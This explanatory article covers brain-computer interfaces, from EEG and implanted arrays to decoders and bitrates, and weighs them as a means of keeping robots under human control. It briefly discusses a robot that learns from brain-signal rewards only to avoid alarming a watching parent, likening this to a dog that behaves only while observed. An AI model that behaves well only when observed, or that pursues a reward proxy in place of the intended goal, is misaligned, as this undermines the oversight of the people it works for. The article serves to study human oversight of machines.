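# Brain-computer interfaces as a means of keeping robots under human control

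## What would it mean to control a robot through brain signals?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and converts it into a signal that a machine can use. Most BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and dates back to Hans Berger's work in 1924. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), traces the name to Jacques Vidal in 1973. In 1991 Wolpaw and colleagues described a system that let people move a cursor up and down a screen by changing a rhythm in their EEG. In 2004 surgeons first implanted a paralysed patient with an electrode array built for a BCI. BCIs can now control cursors, speech synthesisers, wheelchairs and robots.

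Most of this work aims to help people who cannot move or speak. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, says it has worked with more than 30 participants and has US approval to launch a pivotal trial. The trial's results could support a later application to sell the implant, which is still investigational. Other people want to supervise machines more quickly. Burns, in *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, proposes using BCIs for real-time oversight of advanced AI. Some, especially those who favour merging humans with AI, hope that a machine linked to a brain will stay loyal to its owner.

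### From brain to machine and back

Sensors record a signal from the brain. Software cleans the signal, for instance by filtering out the electrical traces of blinks, and extracts features, which are measurable properties such as the strength of a rhythm over one patch of scalp. A trained program called a decoder converts these features into a command or a judgement, and the robot acts on it. The person sees or feels the result and reacts, which changes the brain activity that the sensors record next, so engineers call this a closed loop.

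To train a decoder, researchers record brain activity whose meaning they already know and fit a program to it. *NOIR* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford system that people used to direct robots through 20 household activities. Each user first spent about ten minutes supplying examples by imagining movements of the left hand, the right hand and the legs, and by resting. The decoder then sorted new recordings into those four categories. A decoder of this sort can only estimate what the person had in mind, and it returns one of its four categories even if the person was thinking of something else.

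Users do not always intend the signal they produce. *Consent in flux*, a paper on the ethics of BCIs, calls an interface active when the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, reactive when the user pays attention to something external, such as a flickering light, and passive when the system reads ongoing brain activity without voluntary effort from the user. BNCI Horizon 2020 records an older definition that excludes passive systems because it requires the user to choose to send each message, but newer definitions include them.

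Much of the interest in using brain signals to supervise robots centres on the error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response that follows when a person notices an error. It appears in EEG within about half a second, and the person does not have to decide to produce it. A robot that halts on an ErrP therefore halts because someone's brain registered a mistake, but that person may not have judged that the robot should stop.

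### What the electrodes pick up, and what they cost the wearer

EEG requires no surgery and is the cheapest option, but it is also the least precise. It tracks changes over time well, but its spatial resolution is a few centimetres, and eye movements and other motion contaminate the recording. Jain and colleagues price commercial-grade equipment at $250 to $2,000. The other drawbacks are mostly minor, such as gel in the hair, time spent fitting the cap, tired eyes and sometimes a mild headache. More seriously, up to 30% of users may struggle to reach the accuracy they need even after training.

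Electrocorticography uses electrodes placed on the brain's surface, which avoids the blurring caused by the skull and scalp. The electrodes register the combined activity of roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons, and Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of recordings inside the skull at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG. Implanting the electrodes requires surgery. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a review of medical BCIs, reports that electrodes under the brain's outer membrane carry an infection risk of about 1–3% and a symptomatic bleeding risk of up to 4%. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) caution that studies of epilepsy patients, who wear similar grids for monitoring, involve a different exposure from years of BCI use.

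Users also risk coming to depend on the device. Xing and colleagues describe a participant in Utrecht who used a surface implant independently at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to begin a conversation. Control eventually became unreliable, and she stopped using the system seven and a half years after the operation, although nobody identified a technical fault.

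An intracortical implant places electrodes inside the brain's outer layer, close enough to record individual neurons. The most widely used array has 96 microelectrodes; Neuralink's has 1,024, spread over 64 flexible threads. The longest safety record comes from the BrainGate trial. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* covers 14 implanted adults and 12,203 days, and reports 68 adverse events that investigators attributed to the device, six of them serious. Xing and colleagues note that about half of the 68 were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp, and that no device-related infection inside the skull required hospital treatment. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it covers few people and only one design. Surgery for an implanted BCI can cost $30,000 to $100,000, and scar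 tissue around the electrodes may weaken the signal. A patient with no other way to speak might reasonably accept all this, but a healthy person seems much less likely to accept it just to supervise a household robot.

Brain activity is one of several biosignals, or measurable signals from the body. Robot researchers commonly add the electrical activity of muscles, recorded by electromyography (EMG). A clenched jaw produces a far clearer signal than an imagined hand movement. *NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests of the Stanford system's successor, the decoder picked the right one of four imagined movements 61% of the time, while the detector of jaw tension made no errors. Both versions of the system therefore use muscle tension to confirm or reject what the brain decoder has selected. The safety check in a demonstration of "brain control" may thus depend on the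 jaw muscles, which makes it of little use to someone too paralysed to clench them.

### Four jobs for a human signal

Engineers have to decide what the robot should do with a decoder's output. They can treat it as a command, as in NOIR, where the person chooses an object, an action and a location, and the robot works out the movements. They can also treat it as a veto that stops or blocks an action the robot has already chosen. In 2018, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported on a robot that paused whenever a supervisor's EEG contained an ErrP.

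A signal can also serve as a reward, the number that a learning system is trained to increase. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, show how simple the conversion can be. Their decoder takes a stretch of EEG and estimates the probability *p* that it contains an ErrP. The reward from the brain signal is then

*r* = 1 − *p*

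so that a movement that probably struck the observer as wrong (*p* = 0.8) earns 0.2, and one that probably did not (*p* = 0.1) earns 0.9. The researchers added this number to ordinary rewards and penalties for finishing the task or hitting an obstacle, and used the total to train a simulated robot arm. Nobody watched that arm as it learned. The EEG came from recordings of 12 people who had earlier observed a robot making errors.

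The fourth job of brain signals is to supply evidence about preferences. A reward scores something the robot has just done, whereas evidence about preferences is meant to support conclusions about things it has not done yet. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for looking for this evidence in the brain. All voluntary actions originate in brain activity but reflect only part of it. Present AI systems learn human values from actions, such as ratings of their answers. A brain recording only approximates brain activity, but it might contain information about how a person values things that their ratings leave out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly suggests that brain measurements could reveal more about how people make decisions than their behaviour does.

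The argument holds only if *B*\*(*t*) contains information about values that *A*(*t*) lacks, and a decoder can find it. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, offers this as a hypothesis in a theoretical paper. A brain plausibly holds more information than a rating from one to ten, but that doesn't mean electrodes on the scalp can recover the information about values.

None of the four jobs is tied to a particular brain signal. The ErrP, for example, halted the robot at MIT and supplied a reward in the work of Kim, Shin and Lee. One signal can also do two jobs at once. NOIR records its users' commands and learns from them which object and action to suggest next time, so each command is also evidence of what the person tends to want.

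### Controlling behaviour and constraining goals

We need two more terms to describe what these signals achieve. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it senses. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have a learning system adjust it over many trials to collect more reward. A robot's goal is what it actually tends to bring about after training, and it need not have wishes or feelings to have a goal in this sense. If a robot gets the plates to the sink from many different starting points, and finds another way when a chair blocks its path, then getting plates to the sink is one of its goals. A robot's goal can differ from its instructions and from the reward, which is a number computed during training.

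"Control" can mean that the human signal determines what the robot does, or that it shapes what the robot is trying to do. In some familiar cases only one of these is true, and a useful test for each case is to ask what happens when the signal stops.

A remote-controlled toy car does only what the handset makes it do. The person holding the handset has complete control over the car's behaviour but cannot shape its goals, because it has none. If the handset's battery dies, the car stops responding and does nothing further on its own.

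Suppose a self-driving car is heading to the airport, and the person in the driver's seat has a brake pedal. The car stays put while the driver presses the pedal, but its destination hasn't changed. When the driver releases the pedal, the car sets off for the airport again, perhaps by another road. The driver has real power over the car's behaviour, but only while somebody is paying attention and the brake is working.

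Giving a dog treats for staying off the sofa works differently. The treats don't physically stop the dog, and it may still jump up on any given afternoon. Over some weeks, though, they change what the dog is inclined to do, including when its trainer is out. It is hard to tell exactly what the dog has learned. It may have learned to stay off the sofa, or only to stay off while someone with treats is in the room, and its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the trainer is watching.

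Commands and vetoes control a robot's behaviour directly, but they require a person, a working decoder and enough time. Rewards and evidence about preferences can affect what a robot does even when no signal is arriving, though it is less certain what the robot has learned from them. People who hope that a brain link will keep robots loyal seem to want this lasting influence together with the certainty of a direct command.

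### A robot, a table and a child

Suppose a household robot is clearing the table after a meal. A three-year-old sits at one end, within reach of the robot's arm. The table still has plates, a bread knife and a pot of hot tea on it. A parent across the room is watching and wearing an EEG cap. Parts of this scene already exist, since Zhang and colleagues had people use EEG to direct a robot to set tables and wipe up spills. But their participants sat still in a separate room and watched the robot on a screen, and there was no child beside it.

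If the parent's signal is a command, the parent might look for ten seconds at a flickering outline around the knife's image on a tablet, then imagine a hand movement to select "pick up". The robot then plans the path of its arm. The command doesn't specify that path, so it may cross in front of the child's face.

With a veto, the robot chooses on its own to move the knife. When the parent sees the blade swing towards the child, their brain produces an ErrP, the decoder detects it and the arm stops. If this happens quickly enough, the child is safe for the moment. But the veto doesn't change the policy that chose the path, so the robot may choose it again unless someone changes the policy.

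A signal used as a reward changes how the robot moves in future and doesn't have to stop the current movement. The swing past the child gets a low reward and a wider path gets a high one, so over many evenings the policy shifts towards wide paths. The robot has to make some bad movements, in simulation or in the kitchen, before it can learn to avoid them. The parent can't tell from the wide paths alone whether the robot tends to keep knives away from children or to avoid movements that alarm a parent wearing a cap.

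A robot that uses brain signals as evidence about preferences would have to apply that evidence to new situations. From a strong response to the knife near the child and a weak one to a chipped plate, the robot might estimate that the parent cares far more about the child than about crockery or speed. The following week, when the parent isn't wearing the cap, it would carry a pan of soup the long way round to avoid the child. If the strong response was surprise at a sudden movement, the robot might instead learn to avoid sudden movements and carry the soup very slowly and smoothly over the child's head.

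## How does brain activity move a robot, and how well does it work today?

A person using a brain-computer interface can influence the robot only through what a decoder infers from their brain activity, and a decoder can infer much more from some recordings than from others. With an implant, it can estimate many times a second which way the person wants a hand to move. EEG usually only lets it pick one option from a short list, and the robot's software then works out how to carry it out.

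### From voltage to velocity

The peer-reviewed study *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues, 2012) describes two people who steered a robotic arm with signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that directs movement. Both participants, a 58-year-old woman (S3) and a 65-year-old man (T2), had lost the use of their limbs and their speech after a brainstem stroke. Each had a 96-electrode array, 4 millimetres square, implanted in the area that controls the dominant hand.

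Each electrode measures a voltage, which the system samples 30,000 times a second. When a neuron near the electrode fires, the voltage dips briefly, in what is called a spike. Software filters out slower fluctuations and counts how often the voltage falls below a threshold in each short time bin, which lasted 100 milliseconds for S3 and 20 milliseconds for T2. For S3 the threshold was 4.5 times the signal's typical size, so ordinary noise rarely reached it. The software leaves out electrodes whose counts carry little information about direction, so the velocity decoder used between 13 and 50 electrodes, depending on the session.

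Many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster when a person intends to move in one direction and more slowly when they intend the opposite. The decoder rests on a linear model of this tendency:

*z* = *b* + *Hd*

Here *d* is the direction the person intends, written as three numbers for left–right, near–far and up–down. The list *z* contains the electrodes' crossing rates, and *b* contains their baselines, the rates when the person intends no particular direction. Each row of the table *H* records how much one electrode's rate rises or falls for movement along each axis.

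Suppose one electrode registers 10 crossings a second at baseline, 16 when the person intends to move right and 4 when they intend to move left. Then *b* = 10 and *H* = 6, and a rate of 13 points to *d* = 0.5, a weak intention to move right. But neurons are noisy, and the 13 could easily be a chance fluctuation. A Kalman filter deals with this by combining the new counts with its previous estimate. In every bin it makes a prediction and then corrects it:

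*d*⁻(*t*) = *A* *d̂*(*t* − 1)

*d̂*(*t*) = *d*⁻(*t*) + *K* [*z*(*t*) − *b* − *H* *d*⁻(*t*)]

The hat marks an estimate, and the raised minus sign marks a prediction. *A* sets how much of the last bin's intention carries over into this one. The square brackets contain the difference between the rates the electrodes recorded and the rates the model gives for the predicted intention. *K*, the gain, sets how much that difference changes the estimate.

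If the last estimate was 0.8 and *A* is 0.965, the value Hochberg and colleagues used, the prediction is 0.772, and the electrode should register about 14.6 crossings a second. Suppose it registers 13, which is 1.6 fewer than predicted. With a gain of 0.04, the new estimate is about 0.71, so the arm keeps moving right but slightly more slowly. A person who changes their mind has to keep producing the new pattern for several bins before the arm fully follows.

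The filter recalculates the gain from the errors it can expect:

*P*⁻ = *A P Aᵀ* + *W*

*K* = *P*⁻*Hᵀ* (*H P*⁻*Hᵀ* + *Q*)⁻¹

*P* measures the uncertainty in the last estimate, *W* how much intentions tend to change between bins, and *Q* how badly the linear model fits the recorded rates. (The superscript *T* means swapping a table's rows and columns.) Noisy electrodes make *Q* large and the gain small, so the arm tends to stay on its earlier course. A larger *W* raises the gain, which gives the new counts more weight. After each correction, the filter reduces the uncertainty to *P* = (*I* − *KH*)*P*⁻, where *I* is the identity matrix, and moves on to the next bin.

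Hochberg and colleagues calculated *H* and *Q* from recordings but chose *A* and *W* by hand, because the values they had previously obtained from smooth, pre-programmed movements made the arm too sluggish. So how quickly the arm responds when the user changes their mind depends partly on values chosen by an engineer.

The robot used the estimate as the velocity for its hand, and the arm's own controller calculated how to turn each joint to produce that velocity. A separate classifier checked the previous 300 milliseconds of brain activity for the pattern that S3 and T2 produced when they imagined squeezing a hand, and closed the robot's hand when it found that pattern. The control software kept the arm inside virtual boundaries so it would not hit the table, the target stand or the participant. The participants watched the arm and corrected its course as it moved.

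To find the numbers in *H*, the researchers first ran the arm through pre-programmed movements for less than four minutes while the participant imagined controlling it. This gave them a rough decoder. The participant then steered the arm towards targets in four to eight further blocks of trials. The software helped by reducing any movement off the straight line to the target, and it helped less each time until the participant had full control. Throughout, the researchers assumed that the participant wanted to move the arm straight to the target. Calibration took 31 minutes on average, and they repeated it at the start of every session.

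### The first implant-driven arms

In the main test, motorised levers raised foam balls 6 centimetres across, one at a time. The robot's hand opened only 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as the ball, and the participants couldn't choose the hand's orientation, so they had to approach the ball from the right angle. Participant S3 used an arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and a prosthetic arm from the American company DEKA. Participant T2 used only the DEKA arm.

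| Participant and arm | Trials | Touched the ball | Grasped the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, DLR arm | 80 | 48.8% | 21.3% |
| S3, DEKA arm | 78 | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| T2, DEKA arm | 45 | 95.6% | 62.2% |

A successful reach and grasp typically took nine to ten seconds. T2's 62% success rate is remarkable for someone who can't move his arms, but it is far too low for a robot that handles bread knives near a child.

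S3 also used the DLR arm to drink coffee through a straw, the first time she had brought a drink to her own mouth since her stroke more than 14 years earlier. She succeeded in four of six attempts. The other two ended early because the hand was badly aligned and the arm might have pushed the bottle off the table. To make the task easier, the researchers had S3 steer the arm only across the tabletop, without controlling its height, and used her imagined squeeze to trigger one of four ready-made actions, such as closing the hand and lifting the bottle or tilting it towards her. Software selected the action according to the stage of the task and the position of the hand. A researcher stood nearby to watch her and the arm.

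*A Brain-Controlled Quadruped Robot* reviews a 2013 study in which Collinger and colleagues gave one woman with tetraplegia finer control. Using two 96-electrode arrays, she could control a prosthetic hand's position, orientation and grip, seven dimensions in all. A 2015 follow-up added commands for different hand shapes, bringing the total to ten dimensions, and she performed well above chance. For the parent in the kitchen, orientation could matter as much as position, since it determines which way the knife points.

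### Choosing from a menu with EEG

Electrodes on the scalp pick up rhythms that large groups of neurons produce together, but they can't detect the spikes of individual neurons. Engineers mostly use two ways of changing these rhythms on purpose.

In the first, the person imagines a movement. When someone imagines moving their right hand, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second weakens over the left side of the brain, which controls that hand. Imagining a left-hand movement tends to weaken it over the right side. A decoder can therefore tell the two apart from the strength of the rhythm at different places on the scalp.

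The other method uses flickering targets. If the outline of a cup on a screen flickers 10 times a second and the outline of a kettle 12 times, the visual areas at the back of the brain respond at the frequency of whichever one the person is looking at. The decoder identifies the target from the frequency that stands out. Users need almost no training, but they have to look at the flicker, so a parent selecting objects on a tablet is not watching the robot's arm at the same time.

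In both cases a classifier turns the features into a choice. A simple linear one gives each option *k* a score

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *x* + *c*ₖ

and picks the option with the highest score. The list *x* holds the features. The weights *w*ₖ, which come from training data, set how much each feature counts for or against option *k*, and *c*ₖ is a constant that makes the option more or less likely from the start. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible calculation but still ends with a score for each option.

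Researchers can get continuous movement from EEG by combining many such choices in quick succession or by converting the strength of a rhythm into a speed. By 2016, others had used non-invasive BCIs to control wheelchairs and quadcopters. In *Noninvasive Electroencephalogram Based Control of a Robotic Arm*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had 13 people reach for and grasp objects with a robotic arm. They split the task into two simpler, consecutive stages so that participants didn't have to control every dimension at once. Participants learned to steer the arm within a few training sessions and could still do it months later.

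People using such systems often have to learn arbitrary pairings between the limb they imagine moving and the direction the robot moves. The peer-reviewed study *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level* (Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues, 2025) tested a more natural match. For example, when a participant imagined moving their thumb, the robot moved its thumb. This is hard with EEG because the brain areas for different fingers of one hand are small and overlap heavily.

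Ding and colleagues recruited 21 able-bodied people who had used BCIs before. Each did one session to train a personal decoder, then two sessions controlling the robot hand with imagined movements. Halfway through each robot session, the researchers retrained the decoder on that day's recordings. After this retraining and one session of practice, the decoder identified the correct finger in 80.56% of trials when choosing between thumb and little finger (chance is 50%). With the index finger added, accuracy fell to 60.61% (chance is 33%).

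These figures somewhat overstate how well participants controlled the robot. The decoder classified many short segments of each trial, and the researchers counted the trial as correct if a majority vote across the segments gave the correct finger. But the robot moved its fingers during the trial, so the wrong finger could move for part of a trial that counted as correct. The participants were also healthy, experienced BCI users. *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control in BCI-Naïve Stroke Survivors* reports a test of the same design with nine stroke survivors who had never used a BCI, six of whom had impaired movement on one side. They needed more preparation, with two sessions of moving a cursor by imagining movement and two to train the decoder, before seven sessions with the robot hand.

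### Arms, wheelchairs and robot dogs since 2025

The strongest recent result for a robotic arm comes from Karunesh Ganguly's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cell* in March 2025. Marks gives the university's account in *AI-Powered Brain Implant Lets Paralyzed Man Control Robotic Arm*. The electrodes sat on the surface of the participant's brain and covered a much wider area than Hochberg's array. He spent two weeks imagining simple movements of his fingers, hands and thumbs while the team collected training data. His first attempts with the real arm were imprecise, so he practised on a virtual arm that showed him how accurate his imagined movements were.

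Whalen (2025) reports that he then picked up, turned and moved blocks, and that he could open a cabinet, take out a cup and hold it under a water dispenser. The cabinet task is much more complex than the one with foam balls on levers, because it combines several different movements and a mistake in one can spoil the next.

Neuralink has also moved from cursors to robots, though most of the evidence comes from the company and its participants. Neuralink said in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) that it intended to extend its implant to robotic arms and wheelchairs. In November 2024 it started CONVOY, a trial for people who already had the implant. According to the registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Control of Assistive Devices Via Brain-Computer Interface Technology*, the trial tests whether they can control assistive devices such as a robotic arm. A copy on Syfrah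 gives a target of three participants.

Neuralink's second participant, whom the company calls Alex, has used the arm to write on a whiteboard, as a picture on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page shows. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* reports that after engineers worked overnight on the robot's software and some of its hardware, Alex thought it worked ten times better than the day before. His estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates that part of what looks like better brain control can come from improvements to the robot.

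Nick Wray, who has the motor neurone disease ALS, used the arm over three eight-hour days. According to The Dallas Express, which drew on his own account, he picked up a cup, put on a hat, microwaved food and opened a refrigerator. The implant clearly lets people do these things when they otherwise could not. But nobody can calculate a success rate from clips of only the successful attempts, and Hochberg and colleagues' table would look very different if it left out the failed grasps.

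There is less to report on wheelchairs. Neuralink repeated its plan for wheelchairs when it introduced Alex, but the short description of its current device trial mentions only a computer and a robotic arm. Its most recent demonstrations suggest that the implant could supply the commands a wheelchair needs. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a participant who worked separate controls on a games console by imagining different movements. Imagining a tap of the ring finger pressed one button, and imagining a slide of the right hand raised the nose of an aeroplane in the game. A mistake would be more dangerous in a wheelchair, which can roll off a kerb.

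For EEG, the most ambitious claims come from BrainCo, a Hangzhou company that showed a brain-controlled robot platform at a Chinese AI conference in July 2026. TechNode's *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports the company's claims that people wearing its headset can command humanoid robots, robotic arms and robot dogs, and that the platform also generates data for training robots to interact with people. The article does not give the accuracy, the number of commands or the number of users. Since experienced users in a laboratory controlled three robot fingers with about 61% accuracy, a BrainCo user probably chooses among a few actions that the robot can already carry out. The decoder may therefore contribute no more to a humanoid walking across a room than to a robot finger bending, although the walk looks much more impressive.

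### Why performance differs and decays

Two people with the same implant can get quite different results. With the DEKA arm, T2 touched the ball in nearly 96% of trials and S3 in 69%. S3's array had been in place for more than five years and T2's for five months. By then, fewer of her electrodes contributed than in her first years, and the spikes they picked up were weaker. But the researchers also used shorter time bins and an extra correction for T2, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from the people, the electrodes or the software. Results vary among Neuralink's participants too. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a dossier based on the company's publications, says that several of them have matched the cursor performance of able-bodied people using a mouse, which implies that others have not. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* quotes a company statement that calls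 understanding such variations a primary aim of its growing trials.

Electrodes can also move. In the weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant, some of its threads slipped out of his brain. A Neuralink chart shows his best daily cursor performance falling to about a quarter of its early peak. The company wrote only that "a number of threads" had retracted, while Arbaugh put the share at about 85%, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His medical team preferred to avoid another operation, so engineers instead made the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and improved the decoder and the interface. By the company's figures, performance then rose above where it had started.

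This recovery is encouraging, and it fits with Hochberg and colleagues' work, in which a few dozen electrodes or fewer were enough to control an arm. But the episode also shows that a link can weaken suddenly. Someone relying on the implant to supervise a machine would have had much less control for a while, even though what they wanted the machine to do had not changed.

Before operating on Alex, Neuralink took steps to reduce brain movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Its *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reports no retraction. But Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Elon Musk's estimate at the time that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. Retraction therefore can't be the only reason electrodes provide no signal. According to a company figure in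 Tesla Mag, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the fixes.

A decoder can get worse even when every electrode stays in place and keeps working, because the brain activity that goes with a given intention changes over time. If the electrode with a baseline of 10 crossings a second gradually shifts to a baseline of 13 and the decoder still uses 10, the decoder will detect a weak intention to move right when the person intends no movement. The arm will drift right, and the person will have to try to move it left to hold it still.

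Hochberg and colleagues countered this by re-estimating the baselines after every block of trials. For T2, they also kept a running average of the faster decoded velocities, weighted towards roughly the last 30 seconds, and subtracted it from each new command. If the arm had been tending right, the software pushed it back to the left. This works well for reaching back and forth between targets. But if T2 had wanted to keep moving right for half a minute, the correction would have removed part of the movement he intended, because the software could not distinguish a steady intention from a steady error.

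A related problem for recalibration in general is knowing what the user intends. During calibration, the researchers knew where the target was and could assume that the participant wanted to reach it. They could no longer assume this once participants were avoiding obstacles or fetching coffee, so they had to use each electrode's average rate in place of its baseline. They found little difference between the two in the blocks where they could compare them. When someone uses a robot freely at home, though, there is often no independent record of what they intended, so it is hard to tell whether the decoder has begun to misread them.

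EEG decoders also need fresh data, because a cap rarely sits in the same place twice and a user's brain rhythms change with tiredness. When Ding and colleagues ran several versions of their decoder on recordings from the second robot session, the version retrained that day did better than the one retrained in the previous session. Some of the gain may have come from having more data overall, but it can't have come from participants getting better at the task, since both versions were tested on the same recordings.

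The UCSF team found a way to recalibrate much less often. They compared the patterns for different imagined movements. In a preprint of the work, *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues call the relative distances between these patterns "remarkably stable". If each imagined movement were a town on a map, with its position set by the activity at all the electrodes, the towns would shift slightly from day to day but keep the same layout.

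The brain activity that accompanies a given intended movement shifts from day to day, so a decoder trained on a single day soon starts to misread some of it. The team instead trained theirs on recordings from many days so that it could allow for the usual shifts. Whalen reports that the system then remained stable for seven months before it needed a recalibration, which took 15 minutes. Hochberg and colleagues had needed about 30 minutes of calibration at the start of every session. It's unclear how well the method will work for other people, for finer movements or with electrodes that record single neurons.

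There is some evidence that patterns from single-neuron implants also keep their layout. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, followed two people with implants for 1,106 and 871 days. The participants repeatedly imagined reaching from a central point to targets around it. The researchers reduced each day's recordings to a few main patterns shared by many neurons, then looked for the transformation that best aligned one day's patterns with another's. If such a transformation exists, software can use it to convert new recordings so that an old decoder still works. But the researchers needed people to imagine the same known movements on both days to find it, so a household user would probably still have to stop now and then to do a set exercise for the decoder.

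## How much of a robot's behaviour can a brain signal specify?

Even with a freshly calibrated decoder, a person can specify only as much of a robot's behaviour as the interface can transmit. Engineers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. The information transfer rate is the number of bits per second that a person conveys through an interface, after allowing for errors. Current interfaces carry between a small fraction of a bit and roughly ten bits per second, while the motors of an ordinary robot arm receive thousands.

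### Counting the bits in a choice

Most BCI researchers use a formula from Wolpaw and colleagues, the group behind the early EEG cursor. If the person has *N* options and the decoder picks the right one with probability *P*, each selection conveys

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

bits. The first term is what a perfect selection would convey. The other two are negative, and they take away the doubt that remains about what the person meant. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to want any of the options and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones.

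With four options and 80% accuracy, this comes to 2 − 0.26 − 0.78 = 0.96 bits. Getting one choice in five wrong therefore removes more than half the information, because the robot can't determine which selections are wrong or which of the three other options the person wanted. If each selection takes four seconds, the rate is about 0.24 bits per second.

By this formula, the NOIR 2.0 decoder's 61% accuracy with four options comes to about 0.42 bits per choice. In the finger experiment by Ding and colleagues, choosing between two fingers at 80.56% accuracy conveyed 0.29 bits. Adding the index finger as a third option reduced accuracy to 60.61% and the information per choice to 0.22 bits.

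Wolpaw's formula measures what an ideal code could get through the link, but people don't use ideal codes. Someone who types a wrong letter deletes it and tries again. Researchers who test cursors therefore often use the "achieved bitrate":

*R* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*)/*t*

Here *C* is the number of correct selections and *E* the number of errors in *t* seconds. Each error cancels one correct selection, because the person has to use one to delete it, and the formula uses *N* − 1 because one option serves as the delete key. In the example with four options, both measures give about 0.24 bits per second. At 50% accuracy, though, the achieved bitrate is zero, since every correct selection is needed to delete an error, while Wolpaw's formula still gives 0.21 bits per choice. The achieved bitrate seems closer to what matters for a robot, but it assumes that the person can undo every mistake,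 which isn't possible if, for example, the robot has spilled hot tea over the table.

### Measured rates, in people and in sheep

*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian et al., 2017) was the benchmark for years. Three people with implants in the motor cortex moved a cursor to whichever square of a 6 × 6 grid the computer indicated, and selected it. They averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. The fastest participant reached 4.16 on a 9 × 9 grid, even though he selected slightly fewer squares per second, because each one counted for 6.3 bits instead of 5.1. The rate therefore depends partly on the test. The researchers were measuring peak performance, and they recalibrated or corrected the decoder before each set of tests. In the earlier EEG studies they surveyed, people with motor impairments had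 managed between 0.01 and 0.60 bits per second.

Neuralink now claims much higher rates. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* reports the company's claim that able-bodied people usually work a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and that several of its participants have exceeded this range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. These are the company's own figures, and the article doesn't say what size of grid he used or how long he kept it up. In August 2024, Popular Science quoted Elon Musk as expecting 100 or even 1,000 bits per second in the years to come.

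The figure for the mouse also varies with the measure. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* uses pointing throughput, which accounts for the target's distance and size. The paper reports about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.32 to 0.47 for the Brainfingers device. A participant who outperforms one laboratory's mouse users on one task may therefore not outperform the mouse users in another laboratory.

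The highest figure comes from sheep. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant on SONIC, a benchmark the company devised. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep with electrodes in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and a decoder predicted from the brain recordings which tones the sheep had heard. The rate is the mutual information between the tones and the predictions, meaning how much the predictions reduce uncertainty about the tones. The delay at this rate was 56 milliseconds. With a delay of 11 milliseconds, the rate was over 100 bits per second.

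In one demonstration, the researchers assigned a sequence of five tones to each letter and played text they had chosen to the sheep through a loudspeaker. The decoded text appeared at the speed of a skilled reader. SONIC is a reasonable way to compare devices, since it measures how much a device can pick up from brain tissue that is responding to a known input, but it doesn't measure how fast a person could control anything. Paradromics itself cautions, in its account of a later conference presentation, that SONIC performance "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

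The same account reports that when engineers excluded electrodes at random, the rate was close to zero with one electrode and still rising at the full 420, so the hardware was still a limit in the sheep. A person using an implant to make choices may face a different limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the capacity of an interface, the information a decoder can extract, and what a person can select and confirm as their own. More electrodes increase the capacity and usually the extractable information, but they help with selecting and confirming only until the person can't make choices any faster.

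### Is ten bits a second a human limit?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that people reach that point at around 10 bits per second. Its simplest example is a good typist, who writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that makes 10 bits per second. A character carries so little information, even on a keyboard with dozens of keys, because English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess the next letter. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

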